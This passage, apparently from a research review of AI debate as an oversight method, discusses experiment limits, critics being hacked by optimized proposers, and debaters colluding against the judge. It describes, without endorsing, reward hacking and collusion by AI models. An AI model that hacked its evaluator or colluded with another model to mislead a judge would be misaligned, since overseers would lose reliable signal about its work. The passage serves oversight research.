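The disagreement about fixed critics may be due to differences in how strongly the proposer is optimized. Selecting the best of 20 solutions may not be enough to find a fixed critic's weak points, whereas training on thousands of examples may be. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility. Their method also can't show a model learning a trick on one question and using it on the next, which is how hacking seems to spread in real training. With only 28 questions, they could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

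### Training without an answer key

All these training experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to detect hacking. Debate training would be most useful where no such answers exist, as in open-ended research, summaries of long documents or questions of value, but it is not yet known whether it would work there. Unlike a false step in a mathematical proof, a weak argument about research priorities may not contradict anything the judge can check. A 150-word limit might also do much more harm when an objection depends on context.

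Even in mathematics, the experiments scored only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a critic who finds the fault still loses if the answer is correct. The experiments with trained debaters also relied on LLM judges, so they don't show how well people would judge debates between such debaters.

The debaters in these experiments also had no reason to collude against the judge. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude instead. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training early, before a model becomes misaligned, but they haven't tested whether that works.

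One proposal for tasks without an answer key is to train debaters against a small judge and treat the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as the correct answers. This could reveal tricks that fool only the small judge, but if both judges make the same error, debaters who exploit it would still appear to improve.
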